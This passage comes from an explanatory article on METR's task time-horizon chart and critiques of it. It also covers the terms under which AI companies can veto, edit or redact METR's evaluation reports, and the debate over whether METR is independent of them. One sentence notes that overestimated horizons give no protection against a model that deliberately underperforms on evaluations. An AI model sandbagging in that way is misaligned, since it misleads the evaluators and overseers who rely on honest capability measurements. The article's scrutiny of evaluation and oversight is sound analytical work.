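Most of these flaws would make horizons too long. Leaked answers raise a model's score, slow contractors raise the number of hours attached to each task, and tidy tasks are easier than real work. Overestimated horizons are a problem in advertising because customers would expect more than the model can deliver, but they leave room for error in the argument that a model is too weak to be dangerous. If GPT-5's true horizon was one hour instead of two, METR's conclusion that the model could not automate AI research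 becomes stronger. Witkin's critique therefore weakens the popular use of the graph more than the use OpenAI and METR made of it in the GPT-5 card. However, these overestimates don't protect against errors in the other direction, such as those caused by a model that deliberately underperforms.

Defenders usually answer that the trend matters more than the level. If every human time were double what it should be, correcting the times would lower the line on the chart but keep its slope. Witkin replies that the errors are probably not uniform. Almost anyone takes about the same time on a very short task, but an expert might finish a long one in a fraction of the time a newcomer needs. Correcting for this would compress the scale and make progress look slower. This is a good reply, and the existing checks don't fully address it. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times hardly change when failed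 human attempts are counted differently, but that finding doesn't cover the effect of who does the task.

METR did not comment before Witkin's article appeared. According to *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, one of the original paper's authors has since explained why the central findings hold up against criticism of the methods. METR also has evidence from outside its own suite. In July 2025 it compared nine benchmarks in fields including science, robotics and self-driving, and it describes the rates of improvement as generally similar to the original seven-month doubling. These data do not depend on the contractors Witkin criticizes, so the general pattern of fast growth is better supported than any one model's horizon.

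One of Witkin's complaints is about publicity more than method. METR's summary of the original paper refers to "the length of tasks AI agents can complete" and extrapolates to tasks that take people days or weeks. Witkin calls this kind of phrasing misleading because readers will take it as a claim about all tasks and all people. METR corrects this impression at length in later notes, but many more people read a summary than a correction.

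### Who controls the text

If a company could rewrite METR's findings, it would matter little whether they appeared in a system card or a launch post. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it free access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. This support has some value to METR, though it gives the companies less influence than a fee would.

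The companies' rights over the text have varied:

| Text | What the company could do | What METR could do |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's February Risk Report (May 2026) | Veto publication of the whole review | Publish, since Anthropic did not use the veto |
| Report on GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | Withhold approval; legally block risk conclusions that depend on nonpublic information | Publish whatever depended only on information that is now public |
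| METR's text in the cards for Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 (September to November 2026) | Review and edit | Write the draft and sign off on the final version |
| Assessment of Anthropic (November 2026) | Redact nonpublic information | Disclose that redactions took place and whether findings depended on them |

METR wrote its report on Sol under much the same terms as its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: a nondisclosure agreement, approval by OpenAI, and an informal understanding that the review would look only for confidential information. METR again says it changed no conclusions as a result and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. It finds such reviews reasonable because developers will share more technical detail if they can prevent accidental leaks.

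These terms protect a time-horizon estimate better than a judgment about risk. Once a model is public, METR can measure it without anyone's permission, so an unwelcome estimate that a company suppressed before launch would probably appear on METR's chart some weeks later. A risk conclusion is easier to suppress because it draws on information about incidents, training methods and internal use that only the company can reveal. In the GPT-5 evaluation, for example, OpenAI could have blocked METR's risk conclusion much more effectively than its time-horizon estimate of 2 hours 17 minutes.

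The November terms are better for readers. Despite Anthropic's heavy redactions, METR could list which important evidence it was and wasn't able to discuss. Under the Sol terms, readers would have had no guarantee of learning that a conclusion had been blocked.

Anthropic now presents these arrangements as part of its public case for trust. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published eleven days before the stock-market filing, announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic wants to be accountable for decisions even when it can't publish all the evidence behind them, and says outside evaluators can report reasoned conclusions instead. One of its requirements is independence, meaning that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally.

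The blogger SE Gyges doubts that METR can play this role, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is too close to Anthropic, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges writes that a financial auditor with such ties would probably have to step aside.

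METR's published judgments are the best evidence against the charge that it is too friendly. In May it wrote that Anthropic's Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion, and in November it found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold. An evaluator that wanted to please the company would not have written either of these. But published disagreements can't rule out that social ties influence which questions METR asks or how hard it pushes for an answer.

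Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and named METR as an example. But bank supervisors have legal powers, while METR works under an agreement. When Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power, METR could report the change but could not insist on the check.
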